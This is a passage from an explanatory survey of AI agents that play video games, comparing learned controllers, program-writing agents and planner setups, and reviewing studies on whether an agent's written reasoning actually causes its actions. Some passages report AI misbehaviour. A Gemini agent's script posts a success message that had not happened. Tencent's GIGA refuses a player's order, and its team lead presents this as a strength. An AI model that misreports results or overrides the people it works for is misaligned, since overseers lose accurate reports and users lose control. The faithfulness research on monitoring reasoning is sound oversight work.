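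SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its core model, its data and its reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the doubling alone which of these mattered most. SIMA 2 succeeds at some tasks in held-out environments and can teach itself new skills there.

### Lumine

Lumine uses a smaller openly available model, Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters. Its training data came from contractors who recorded 2,424 hours of *Genshin Impact*. Each started with a new account and played through all of Mondstadt, the first region of the game, which took about 30 hours on average. ByteDance's team then trained the model in three stages:

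| Stage | Data | Input | Output | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,731 hours of play | Frames | Actions | Lumine-Base |
| Instruction following | 200 hours with instructions | Frames and an instruction | Actions | Lumine-Instruct |
| Reasoning | 15 hours with written thoughts | Frames and the latest thought | Sometimes a new thought, then actions | Lumine-Thinking |

The first stage uses the loss given above without the instruction l. The network first became good at interacting with objects, then at basic fighting and using menus, and last at the game's special mechanics and navigation. It learned all of this by predicting key presses from frames, with almost no labels. The second stage added instructions, in an amount equal to about 8% of the recorded play. So it seems likely that the model learned most of its skills without language, and that the second stage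 mainly taught it which skill goes with which instruction.

Lumine-Instruct succeeded at more than 80% of short tasks, which lasted from ten seconds to several minutes and included collecting things, fighting, solving puzzles and talking to characters. This figure is the most direct evidence of how well Lumine follows instructions, but it comes from a single game and can't be compared with SIMA 2's results, which used different tasks.

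The reasoning stage changed what the agent responds to. If h_t stands for the frames, thoughts and actions so far, the final model works as

π(r_t, a_t | h_t) = π(r_t | h_t) · π(a_t | r_t, h_t),

where r_t is an optional new thought. At most steps the model writes no thought and keeps acting on the last one. It writes a new thought when something changes, for example when a plan fails or a task is complete. The user's instruction l no longer appears in the formula, because a thought that the model wrote itself has taken its place.

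The final model completed the Mondstadt storyline, which takes a person about five hours. Hussey reports that it finished the first act in 56 minutes, compared with 53 for expert players and 78 for novices. The contractors had played these same missions, and 2,424 hours is enough for about 80 full passes through Mondstadt. Lumine's result there is therefore closer to repeating a well-practised route than to exploring, although it still had to handle a live game in which no fight goes exactly like a recorded one.

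Lumine keeps at most the last 20 steps, or four seconds of play, in its context. Older thoughts stay as text and act as its long-term memory. Lumine also finished missions in two other games without training on them.

### Lumine 2

On 1 December, Zou (2026) reported a much larger version of the same approach in *Lumine 2*. Lumine 2 trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, and it still turns pixels into keyboard and mouse actions. It finished the main story of the science-fiction game *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours, or roughly 427,000 consecutive steps at five actions a second. The average player needs 27.3 hours, according to Faisal (2026) in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*. Lumine 2 also finished the main story of *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23 hours, and it completed the main story of a *Cyberpunk* expansion that was not in its training data.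 According to Zou, it is the first agent to complete the main stories of modern big-budget games.

In *Genshin Impact*, Lumine 2 took 14.3 hours to finish the Mondstadt story, compared with five hours for the first Lumine. The difference probably doesn't mean that the newer agent plays worse, because Lumine 2 started from a fresh account, and a new player has to gain levels before the later missions unlock.

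Lumine 2's memory holds the last 24 seconds of play in detail and a rougher history that goes back several minutes. Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model's documentation, gives the limits as 120 frames and 15 episodes of reasoning. So in the twentieth hour of *Cyberpunk 2077*, the agent has no record of the first hour. It can presumably still finish because the game tracks the story and shows the player the current mission and where to go. Zou's analysis of the agent's failures finds that the main bottlenecks are now memory and learning from recent experience, rather than low-level control.

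#### Does Lumine 2 take orders from a user?

Unlike the final version of the first Lumine, Lumine 2 has an input for a user's instructions while it plays. Local Model Watch lists three inputs: screenshots, a general prompt for each game, and a task instruction. The intended uses include "interactive assistance" as well as research, single-player games and game testing.

How reliably it follows them is unclear. The main results are completion times and hours of progress, and Local Model Watch found no benchmark scores in the documentation. Faisal adds that the published material gives neither success rates for individual games nor a count of retries. Retries matter because games usually return players to the last save when they die, so a completed story can include any number of failures.

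Completing a story is also weak evidence that an agent follows a user's instructions, because story games contain many instructions of their own. The Lumine paper chose *Genshin Impact* partly because the game explains each new mechanic on screen and gets harder gradually. An agent that had learned to follow the game's prompts could finish the story with a single standing order from the user, or with none. A better test would be to interrupt Lumine 2 mid-mission and tell it to do something the story does not call for, such as leaving the building and waiting by the car. The share of such orders it carried out would show how much control the user has. SIMA 2's tests are closer to this, because they give the agent a particular instruction and check for that outcome, and some give several instructions in a row.

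### Other learned agents of 2026

Game companies are also building learned agents. In October 2026, a team that included researchers from miHoYo, the company behind *Genshin Impact*, released GameScaling, a family of open models that play games with keyboard and mouse (TechNode, *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse*, 2026).

Tencent's GIGA (General Instructable Game Agent) is a planner-and-controller agent that takes orders from players in shooters such as *The Finals*. 3DM's *腾讯游戏GIGA首次亮相科隆，系统拆解通用游戏智能体的构建路径* (2026) describes how a vision-language model interprets the situation and the player's order, then selects from a library of skills that the team trained with reinforcement learning. These skills run within milliseconds and report back.

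In one of Tencent's demonstrations, a player in the middle of a firefight tells the agent to find a car. The agent refuses because the order conflicts with the more urgent fight, and it keeps shooting. The head of the team, Yang Jingwen, presented this as a strength, arguing that a cooperative agent should listen to the player without obeying blindly. CraftAssist cannot refuse an order on such grounds and starts walking once its parser and memory search succeed.

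## What changes when a language model writes the program?

CraftAssist could not move a rabbit into a box because nobody had written a script for carrying animals. A program-writing agent avoids this problem because its language model writes the missing script when the order arrives, using functions such as "walk to this point" or "dig this block". The model then receives the results or an error message, and revises the program or writes the next one.

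In symbols, the model draws its k-th program from

c_k ~ p(c | l, s_k, c_{k−1}, e_{k−1}),

where l is the instruction, s_k is the game state as text, c_{k−1} is the previous program and e_{k−1} is whatever came back when that program ran. While the new program runs, it alone picks the actions, a = c_k(s). The distribution p comes from a large trained network, like the policy of an end-to-end agent, but everything after it is ordinary code, as in CraftAssist.

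### How Voyager wrote and kept its programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) runs this loop in Minecraft, with OpenAI's GPT-4 writing the programs. Voyager mostly sets its own tasks. One call to GPT-4 proposes a task slightly beyond what the agent has already done, such as crafting an axe. Voyager then searches its library of stored programs for the five most relevant ones and puts them in a prompt, along with the game state and a list of available functions. GPT-4 answers with a plan and a JavaScript program.

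The first attempt often fails. In one case GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe", an item that Minecraft doesn't have. The run stopped with an error naming the item, and GPT-4's next version crafted a wooden axe out of acacia planks. After each run, a separate call to GPT-4 compares the agent's state with the task and either accepts the result or explains what is missing. Voyager stores an accepted program as a new skill, which later programs can call. After four failed rounds, it moves on to another task.

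Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It crafted a diamond tool in one of three runs. Wang and colleagues also put it in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. It completed each task in all three attempts. Without its stored skills, it still succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts but usually needed more rounds.

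The critic could not see the screen, so GPT-4 was instructed to avoid proposing tasks such as building and planting, which are hard to verify from the player's data. Even on suitable tasks, the critic sometimes misjudged the outcome, for example by failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had killed a spider. People could take over both proposing tasks and judging results. They got Voyager to build a house by breaking the job into steps and commenting on how the result looked.

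### The blue house as a program

For the order "go to the blue house", a model might write something like this, in the style of Voyager's stored skills:

```javascript
async function goToBlueHouse(bot) {
  const blue = ["blue_wool", "blue_concrete", "blue_terracotta"];
  const wall = bot.findBlock({
    matching: block => blue.includes(block.name),
    maxDistance: 32
  });
  if (!wall) {
    bot.chat("I can't find a blue house.");
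    return;
  }
  const { x, y, z } = wall.position;
  await bot.pathfinder.goto(new GoalNear(x, y, z, 2));
  bot.chat("I'm at the blue house.");
}
```

CraftAssist can fail at this order if no player has named the house. The program above needs no label, because it replaces "blue house" with a rough test that any block of blue wool, concrete or terracotta within 32 blocks will pass. Someone who reads the test can see how it might go wrong. Mineflayer, the library that supplies these functions, also returns blocks behind solid rock, so blue wool in a buried cellar would pass.

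The line with `goto` calls a pathfinding plugin that uses A*, as CraftAssist's Move task does. According to the plugin's documentation, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, the default settings allow it to break blocks and build towers along the way. The agent could therefore dig down to the cellar and report that it had reached the house. A programmer can turn digging off with one setting, but nothing in the program shows that digging is on.

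### The Gemini agents and the Ender Dragon

By October 2026, models needed much less help. Wang and colleagues had given GPT-4 the task proposer, the critic and ready-made functions for jobs such as mining and fighting. Faldor and colleagues gave their four Gemini 4 Argon agents the standard Mineflayer library with its pathfinding plugin, and added no game-specific tools of their own. In a single paragraph about the game, they told the agents to defeat the Ender Dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode, and let them decide how to divide the work. They also gave the agents more general instructions to verify the results of their actions, build reusable tools, keep shared notes and report honestly.

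The agents played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Within two hours they had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, a dangerous underworld that contains materials needed to reach the dragon. They then had to find a stronghold, an underground structure with a portal to the dragon's realm, the End. A thrown item called an Eye of Ender flies toward the nearest one. One agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds, and computed where the two lines cross by solving

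P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the starting points on the map, u₁ and u₂ are the directions of flight, and t₁ and t₂ are the unknown distances. The two map coordinates give two equations, enough to find both distances. The first line started at about (17.5, −164.5) and had the direction (0.324, −0.946). Following it for about 1,280 blocks leads to the crossing at (432, −1376), which was 43 blocks from the actual portal room. Nobody had written a script for triangulation, and CraftAssist's grammar could not have expressed a request for it.

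The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. All four once jumped into the void on purpose, because the dragon was stuck and would reset once the area was empty. Human players also use this jump as a shortcut, but someone who knew only the agents' goal would probably not have predicted it. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals kept healing the dragon, and worked out how to reach them by climbing stacks of dirt. The dragon died after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 2,783 programs. By then the agents had died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player, and the model calls had cost about $520 at introductory list prices.

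#### Supervision and limits

Researchers could follow the run on a live dashboard and pause or stop it at any time, though they had no cause to intervene. Programs could control only the agent's own character, and could not start other processes or write files. The server recorded every program with its output. A fifth agent, the Observer, did not play. It checked the players' claims against this record and looked for cheating. It found none, and neither did the researchers when they reviewed a sample of the logs by hand. The Observer ran on the same model as the players, Gemini 4 Argon, so it may share some of their blind spots.

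Faldor and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the result. Playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder than playing with the data that Mineflayer supplies. Gemini had also learned a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. The server restarted six times, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. The paper describes only one run, the first they tried, so it can't show how reliably the method works.

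Two hobby projects had also reported killing the dragon. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent did it on Normal difficulty by calling 37 high-level tools. In the other, a planner and an action-selection model played a fixed world on the easier Peaceful difficulty. The DeepMind result stands out because the developers supplied so little. The 37-tool agent's success suggests that a fixed set of actions can be enough to win Minecraft if someone builds the right set.

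### Buddy and the case for reading the game's data

The Gemini run could not show whether a program-writing agent copes with a game it knows nothing about. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026), from the game company Riot Games, provides some evidence. It describes Buddy, an agent from November 2026 that tests games during development. The test game, Dogwood, is an unpublished fantasy role-playing game, so no walkthrough of it could have been in a model's training data.

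Buddy combines an existing language model and coding-agent framework. The developers add tools for observing and acting, a Python server that passes on the commands, and code inside the game that carries them out and reports what happened. The tools give the model the player's inventory and quest progress, nearby characters and objects, dialogue options and the state of any fight. Buddy can also take screenshots, which it mostly does when it gets stuck. It can call the tools one at a time or write a Python program that combines them, for example to visit several places and stop when it finds a certain enemy.

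Given only the order "win the game", Buddy completed both measured quest lines in 12 of 14 runs across several models. The player character in those runs was invincible and won every fight instantly. In a separate run with normal turn-based combat, Buddy finished the main quest in 39 minutes without dying. It also responded to instructions about how to play, though each instruction was tested in only one run. When told to win through heroic conquest, it fought the Goblin King, and when told to avoid unnecessary conflict, it ended the game through diplomacy.

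Maniar and Banatt prefer this design to a trained control policy mainly for practical reasons. A studio can easily give an agent access to its own game's data. Buddy needs no gameplay recordings or training, which matters when the game is unreleased and still changing. The studio can also switch to a better or cheaper model at any time. But they concede that Lumine is better suited to testing action combat, where timing and reactions matter. Buddy's commands also bypass parts of the game that a player would use. For example, when Buddy selects a dialogue option by number, it doesn't test whether a player could click on it.

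A model's speed can greatly affect how well it plays, as results reported by Luo and colleagues show. On RealtimeBench, a set of 60 game tasks with the game state given as text, GPT-6.1 Sol beat a faster decision model in five of six types of game when the game paused for each answer. But it took about 19 seconds per answer, and when the game kept running it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, against 13.5 for the faster model.

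Writing programs helps with this problem because code can react while the model is idle. In Buddy's run with combat, generated programs carried out 35 of the 45 combat actions. But a program only reacts to events the model anticipated when writing it. One of Buddy's programs kept attacking an enemy that was already dead. The Gemini agents had a program running only about 40% of the time, and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next one.

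### What remains of the fixed scripts

A person can still read a model-written program and find faults in it before it runs. One of the sample skills that Wang and colleagues print, craftWoodenPlanks, checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none. It doesn't check again after mining, so it goes on to craft planks from a log type it has recorded as missing. A programmer can spot this by reading about ten lines. Voyager's critic accepted the skill anyway, presumably because the agent already had a log when the skill ran.

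*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that programs written to maximise an agent's reward are not necessarily easy to understand, and that even human-written code can be hard to follow when it is long or uses unfamiliar interfaces. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) turned several kinds of policy into Python programs and found that their interpretability ranking depended on the measure. Decision trees looked more interpretable than neural networks when measured by the time they took to run, but a network could rank higher when measured by program size.

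The Gemini agents also kept 42 helper functions in memory between programs. One helper, which works around a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, appears in 655 programs across all four agents. To know what any of those programs does, a reader also has to know what the helper did when the program ran.

The fixed library still limits what the programs can do in the game. A model can't make the agent fly unless some function allows it. Limits built into the library are firmer than rules written in a prompt. Voyager's prompt includes a rule against searching more than 32 blocks away for materials and the instruction "Do not cheat", but GPT-4 could write a larger number in its code. Dogwood's tools, by contrast, have a short search range built in, so Buddy has to explore to find distant things.

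#### From a menu to a vocabulary

When a language model writes the program, developers no longer have a list of everything the agent might run. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) used the dungeon game NetHack to test the alternative, a language model that picks from 78 hand-written skills. A person can read and test each skill in advance. Averaged over 14 models, agents with the skills got nearly three times as far as agents that chose single game commands, and cost $0.59 per game instead of $4.35. They still completed only about 2% of the game. Cupiał and colleagues point out that no practical library can cover every situation in NetHack. When they removed groups of skills, performance generally dropped less for agents that could fall back on single commands.

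Ten choices from a menu of 78 skills allow about 8 × 10¹⁸ sequences, but every step is a procedure that someone has had the chance to test. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) says that when the model writes code, the skills become "a vocabulary rather than a menu". The model can then define new conditions and loops, such as the check that treats any blue block as a blue house, and no one has tested these.

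The same order may also produce a different program next time. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that the structure and correctness of ChatGPT's code varied significantly between identical requests, and *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) still treats this as an inherent property of such models. Wang and colleagues turned off most of the deliberate randomness in GPT-4's answers, but this removes only part of the variation because the prompt includes the agent's position, inventory and the time of day, which are rarely the same twice.

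A person who has read one program can therefore predict much of what the agent will do until that program ends, but not what the model will write next. For the Gemini agents, the median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and a new one appeared about every 35 seconds across the team, which is faster than a person could review them. Each new program comes from a network with billions of weights that nobody can read, as each key press does in SIMA 2. A program's comments and chat messages are the model's own account and can be wrong. During the Gemini run, one program posted a message reporting a success that had not happened, and two minutes later the agent wrote that the message came from "an unguarded script branch".

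Buddy's successful runs can be turned into fixed scripts that run without a language model. A coding agent using GPT-6 Astra converts the record of a run into a hierarchical task network, a tree of tasks built from 22 game actions and 32 checks on the state of the game. The agent runs the tree, repairs whatever fails and saves the version that works. One such tree completed all of Dogwood in 7.6 minutes. Early versions failed because they relied on details such as the recorded positions of characters who move around, and each saved tree works only for the quest it came from. A studio that wants to test the same quest after every update can accept that restriction, but a player who gives new orders would still need the model.

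## Does a readable plan govern a learned controller?

A program-writing agent runs the text its model writes, so changing a line of code changes the behaviour. Many other agents write a plan or a thought in ordinary language and leave the key presses to a trained network. The text is only one of that network's inputs, and the network may follow it closely, loosely or not at all. A person can't tell which just by reading the text.

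### Planners that instruct a controller

In a planner-and-controller agent, one model turns the order l into a step g, and a second model turns the step into actions:

g ~ π_plan(g | o, l)

a ~ π_control(a | o, g)

The controller receives the plan, g, but not the order, l, so if g is readable, a person can see all the information the controller gets about the order. But the controller also receives the game, o, and the formula doesn't require it to make much use of g.

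SIMA 2 can serve as the controller in such a pair. DeepMind built it on a small Gemini model because it has to react quickly, and *SIMA 2* describes an extension in which the larger Gemini Pro plans. Every k steps, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video and writes SIMA 2's next instruction. It also writes a summary, which it receives at the next call as its memory. The pair built a campfire by following a multi-step diagram. Gemini Pro could hardly have done this alone, since without gameplay training it succeeded at only 7.0% of the team's automatically scored tasks. But a single demonstration can't show how much Gemini Pro adds or how often SIMA 2 follows its instructions.

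In *MoEC*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave identical steps to STEVE-1, a widely used learned controller for Minecraft, to measure how much its results varied. It collected between 2 and 7 seeds and dug up between 8 and 13 blocks of dirt. Someone who had read the step would have known what the agent was going to do, but not how well it would do it.

They blame the single network, which has to store different ways of carrying out the same step in different surroundings. Their own agent, MoEC, keeps a library of "experts", which are small trained output layers on top of an unchanged STEVE-1. GPT-4o writes the step, and a router keeps only the experts whose label matches it exactly. Among these, it picks the expert k with the highest score

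s_k = sim(z, z_k) − β·u_k,

where z is a numerical summary of the latest frames, z_k is the same kind of summary for the situation in which the expert trained, sim measures how similar the two are, u_k is higher for experts with erratic recent results, and β sets how much that counts. If no expert scores high enough, plain STEVE-1 takes over. When a step fails, GPT-4o judges whether the plan or the control was at fault. If it blames the control and no existing expert suits the situation, the system trains a new one.

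The wording of the step therefore always has an effect in MoEC, because it determines which experts are available. Without the library, success at making shears fell from 57.8% to 32.8%, and at making a diamond axe from 8.5% to 4.2%. Success at making a wooden bowl barely changed (95.7% against 93.6%). Training one shared network on several jobs in turn worked badly. After training on logs, then flowers, then dirt, STEVE-1 collected 6.3 blocks of dirt instead of its original 12.2, while MoEC collected 15.4. However, MoEC's success rates come from repeat runs after it had practised on its failures, so some of its lead over other agents may be due to the extra training.

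The step can take forms other than a sentence. *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several formats on a large set of Minecraft tasks. One was a plain movement such as "Go forward, turn left". Another named an action, an object and its position on the screen, as in `Mine(object='oak_log', position=[100, 200])`. A third used one of 15,000 codes that a network had learned from play and that mean nothing to a human reader. No format was best for all kinds of task, so unreadable codes have no general advantage that would justify giving up readable formats.

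OpenHA can also work without the second network. In its fast mode, the large model writes the step, and a small policy carries it out over several moments of play. In its slow mode, the large model writes the step and then the key presses too:

π(g, a | o, l) = π(g | o, l) · π(a | o, l, g)

This removes the small policy as a bottleneck and lets developers train everything together. But the last term now contains l as well as g, so the order can affect the keys without going through the step. The model can write "approach the tree" and then choose its keys using only the order and the picture.

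*3A-VLA* (2026), from Tencent and Zhejiang University, describes an agent that normally passes no text at all during play. In training, its network learns to output two things besides actions. One is a handful of keywords for the intention, such as "waypoint, safezone" for a wordy order about escaping a hazard zone. The other is a grid of eight by eight cells that marks people, vehicles, cover and items on the screen. Training also gives more weight to some recorded actions than others, depending on how well the keywords and the grid fit together. The ablations on Minecraft tasks show what each part contributes:

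| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 24.6% |
| With keywords | 30.2% |
| With grid | 30.6% |
| With both | 36.5% |
| With both and the weighting | 40.4% |

Full written reasoning in place of the keywords, without the grid, gave only 28.3%.

The team also had the model write the keywords before each action during play. The success rate was 39.9% with keywords and 37.6% with both keywords and grid, while the time per step rose from 1.1 seconds to 1.3 and 3.2 seconds, respectively. So learning to name the goal improved the agent, but writing it down during play did not. This is a problem for supervising a game agent by reading the text it writes, because text can improve an agent in training without affecting its later decisions.

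### Thoughts inside one network

SIMA 2 without a separate planner is in the same position as OpenHA's slow mode. In the "ripe tomato" example, its written line about the red house becomes part of the history that its next outputs depend on. *SIMA 2* presents this as the agent using its own inferences to change its behaviour, and that may well be right. But the history also contains the user's words and a picture of a red house, so a network that associates ripe tomatoes with red could walk there without the written line. One could test this by changing "red" to "blue" in the written line and seeing which house the agent goes to.

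The training data does not show whether SIMA 2's written reasoning governs its actions. SIMA 2 learned to write this reasoning from the bridge data, in which Gemini Pro added the reasoning after the gameplay. As with instructions, training does little to make the network depend on this text where the picture already makes the next keys predictable.

Bridge data could also teach a network to depend on the text. Suppose a player walked around a lake on the left when the right was just as good. Gemini Pro has the recording, so it may write "I'll go around on the left". The text then predicts the keys better than the picture does, and a network that uses the text gets a lower loss. Which effect is stronger depends on the examples. The later reinforcement learning mostly scored results, so an agent could do well even if its thoughts didn't match its keys.

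Lumine writes a thought only at some steps, and its designers taught it when to think as well as what to write. *Lumine* gives reasons for avoiding both usual alternatives. A separate planner and controller are hard to train together because each has to adapt while the other is changing. Writing a thought at every step is slow, and in fast, continuous control it is also prone to hallucination, meaning statements that don't match the scene.

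The agent's thoughts probably matter more than SIMA 2's, because a goal from a minute ago survives only as text unless the game displays it. But the text is often out of date. After ten seconds, a thought has already covered 50 steps, and a reader can't tell whether the agent is still acting on it.

### How to test whether the text causes the action

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call a model's reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. They explain that faithful reasoning must match the action, but a match doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful. For example, a driving model might write "slow down for the cyclist" and then slow down because the sight of the cyclist caused both the sentence and the braking.

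A better test keeps the picture and the instruction fixed and changes only the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used a fairly complete set of such edits. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, reversed its decision, or inserted a decision from another scene. They also reworded it without changing its meaning, as a control. The effect of an edit T is

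Δ_T = d(a_T, a) − d(a_paraphrase, a),

where a is the path the model plans from its own reasoning, a_T is the path after the edit, and d is the distance between two paths. The subtraction is needed because a network can react to any change of wording. If reversing "stop" moved the path by 50 centimetres but a harmless rewording moved it by 40, only 10 would count as an effect of the meaning.

Across four driving models, changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. They also erased from the camera images the object cited as the reason for a model's path, to test whether the reasoning and the path would both change.

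### One robot arm, two answers

The most detailed experiments of this kind come from simulated robots and cars, not from game agents. Two of them used DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. It alternates between writing a short piece of reasoning and performing ten small movements. Part of its training was meant to tie its actions more closely to its reasoning.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little sign that the model's written plans were tied to its movements. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper then moved that way 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and didn't noticeably move the other 76.1%. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, because an arm still on its way to an object doesn't need to close its gripper yet, but the opposite movements are harder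 to explain.

They then reran the same 100 episodes with each of several replacements for the reasoning. The arm succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish, 91% with no reasoning, and 91% with "grasp" and "release" reversed. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The edits changed the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, so the text had some effect on the network, but the changes had no clear relation to what the text said.

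Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, got a very different result from the same model. They consistently replaced the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They made this swap in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both, and ran 600 episodes of each kind:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
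| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning text raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and it helped in all ten tasks. The text clearly caused some of the arm's behaviour but did not fully control it. Trinh and colleagues had predicted in writing that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal level, but it remained 38 points below. The wrong text also often named things that weren't on the table, so the arm rarely had to choose between two goals it could reach.

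Trinh and colleagues suggest that the text matters most where the picture does not reveal the task. In the tests above, ten tasks start from the same scene. In earlier runs, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points on these tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other groups, where the scene reveals more of the goal. This probably explains part of the disagreement with Karnik and colleagues, who tested in a wider range of scenes and usually changed just one kind of claim. It doesn't explain all of it, because one of their edits also changed object names, and success stayed at 87%.

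If the suggestion is right, a thought should matter more in an open-world game than in most of these tests, at least when the agent is choosing a goal. A picture of a street with six houses doesn't show which one the user meant. Once the agent is walking towards the red house, the picture mostly determines the next key press, and the thought may have little further effect.

### Evidence from driving and from text agents

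The results for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, also seem to conflict. Karnik and colleagues built a monitor that predicts when the model's reasoning is going wrong and steers it towards more accurate wording. This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one scene, the car was turning left and the arrow was yellow, but it planned to drive on because the light for going straight was green. With corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop. Similar steering also improved DeepThinkVLA's reasoning, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

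Alpamayo 1.5 was also one of the four models in which Manalu and colleagues found only weak coupling. In an experiment on a single scene, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that contradictory reasoning left the model's path unchanged. These findings can all be true if the text makes no difference on most stretches of road but matters in a few ambiguous situations, such as a junction with two signals. Karnik and colleagues also tried a simpler method that picks the best of four complete pieces of reasoning. It raised correctness nearly as much, to 85.9%, but did not reduce collisions on the difficult drives.

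The link between reasoning and action seems stronger in language model agents, whose actions are text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took the prompt from one decision and attached reasoning from another that had led to a different action. When about 90% of that reasoning was included, the agent's preferred action matched the attached reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs. This result is more relevant to planners, such as Gemini Pro or GPT-4o in the agents above, than to the networks that press the keys.

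### A window or a narration?

Cases where correcting a robot's stated reasoning also corrected its behaviour support the view that the reasoning is useful for oversight. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier robot policy whose success on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when its designers rewrote its reasoning using human feedback. In a test of another policy, GraspVLA, researchers paired reasoning for one task with an instruction for a different one. The robot completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. A person can predict much of what such a system is about to do by reading its reasoning, but anyone who can alter that text can redirect the robot, even if the user's instruction is correct.

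Those who see the readable plan as narration worry most about false reassurance. Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as falling cyclists and fires to images from 66 drives. In one case, a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 planned to yield but steered without braking. Its reasoning responded properly to 16.9% of the hazards and its path to 15.4%, but it recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in only 4.6% of cases. The hazards were AI-generated images unlike anything in the training data, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary driving. But a supervisor would most want to rely on the text in rare situations.

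Training can improve the agreement between a model's text and its actions. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to detect contradictions between what a driving model sees, writes and does, and rewarded the model for avoiding them. On drives in Germany, 61.4% of outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% when training rewarded only accurate paths. In the hazard test, the new model scored 7.6%, or about five scenes, compared with three for the others. Even perfect consistency would not prove that the text causes the action.

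*Do What You Say* (2025) addresses the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its actions while the robot is running. According to Karnik and colleagues, the method keeps the written plan fixed and selects from several candidate actions those that follow it. The plan therefore influences what the robot does, whatever the network would have done by itself, so the plan's quality matters more. Karnik and colleagues found that 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's reasoning was wrong, yet the robot arm still succeeded in most episodes, probably in part because it did not follow that reasoning.

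## What happened when both designs met the same task?

Most of the agents described so far were given different tests in different games, so their scores can't show which design works better. A few experiments gave modular and more end-to-end agents the same instructions. These experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and mostly use far smaller language models than today's agents do, and their results conflict on which design is better.

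### The IGLU building contest

In the IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) contest, an agent reads a chat describing a structure and builds it from coloured blocks in a small Minecraft-like world. Kiseleva, Li and colleagues split the first contest into separate tasks because the whole challenge might be too complex for one system (*NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU*, 2021). *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second contest, in which 15 teams made 382 submissions to the building task.

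The contest scored agents by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision P is the share of the agent's changes that were correct, and recall R is the share of the required changes that it made. Suppose the order is to stack four yellow blocks. An agent that places two of them correctly and stops has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If it also puts two blocks in the wrong place, its F1 falls to 0.5.

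The organisers supplied the modular baseline. Its language model received only the chat and wrote simple commands such as "put yellow 1 upper", which a parser turned into block positions. A rule-based module sorted the positions from bottom to top and passed them one at a time to the learned block-placing policy.

The winning team, Happy Iglu, replaced the list of blocks with a vector that a language model produced from the instruction. A single network combined this vector with the picture and past observations to choose each action. The second and third teams kept the baseline's structure and replaced its language model.

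| Entry | Design | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | End-to-end | 0.254 | 0.331 | 0.264 |
| FelipeB | Modular | 0.178 | 0.335 | 0.153 |
| Chuang | Modular | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.138 |
| Organisers' baseline | Modular | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.134 |

Happy Iglu won because it placed more of the blocks that the structure needed. The blocks it placed were no more likely to be right than FelipeB's.

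The winner still relied on some hand-written parts, including input features such as a compass reading. During training, the part of the system that estimates future reward also received the exact positions of the blocks and the target structure. The rules allowed such data in training but not in evaluation.

The organisers also disqualified the two entries most similar to CraftAssist, for exploiting a special feature of the simulator. Both had replaced the baseline's learned policy with a script that moved the agent into a corner and placed blocks by fixed moves, without using the screen image. The contest therefore compared an end-to-end network with modular agents whose executor was also learned, and it provides no evidence about scripted tasks.

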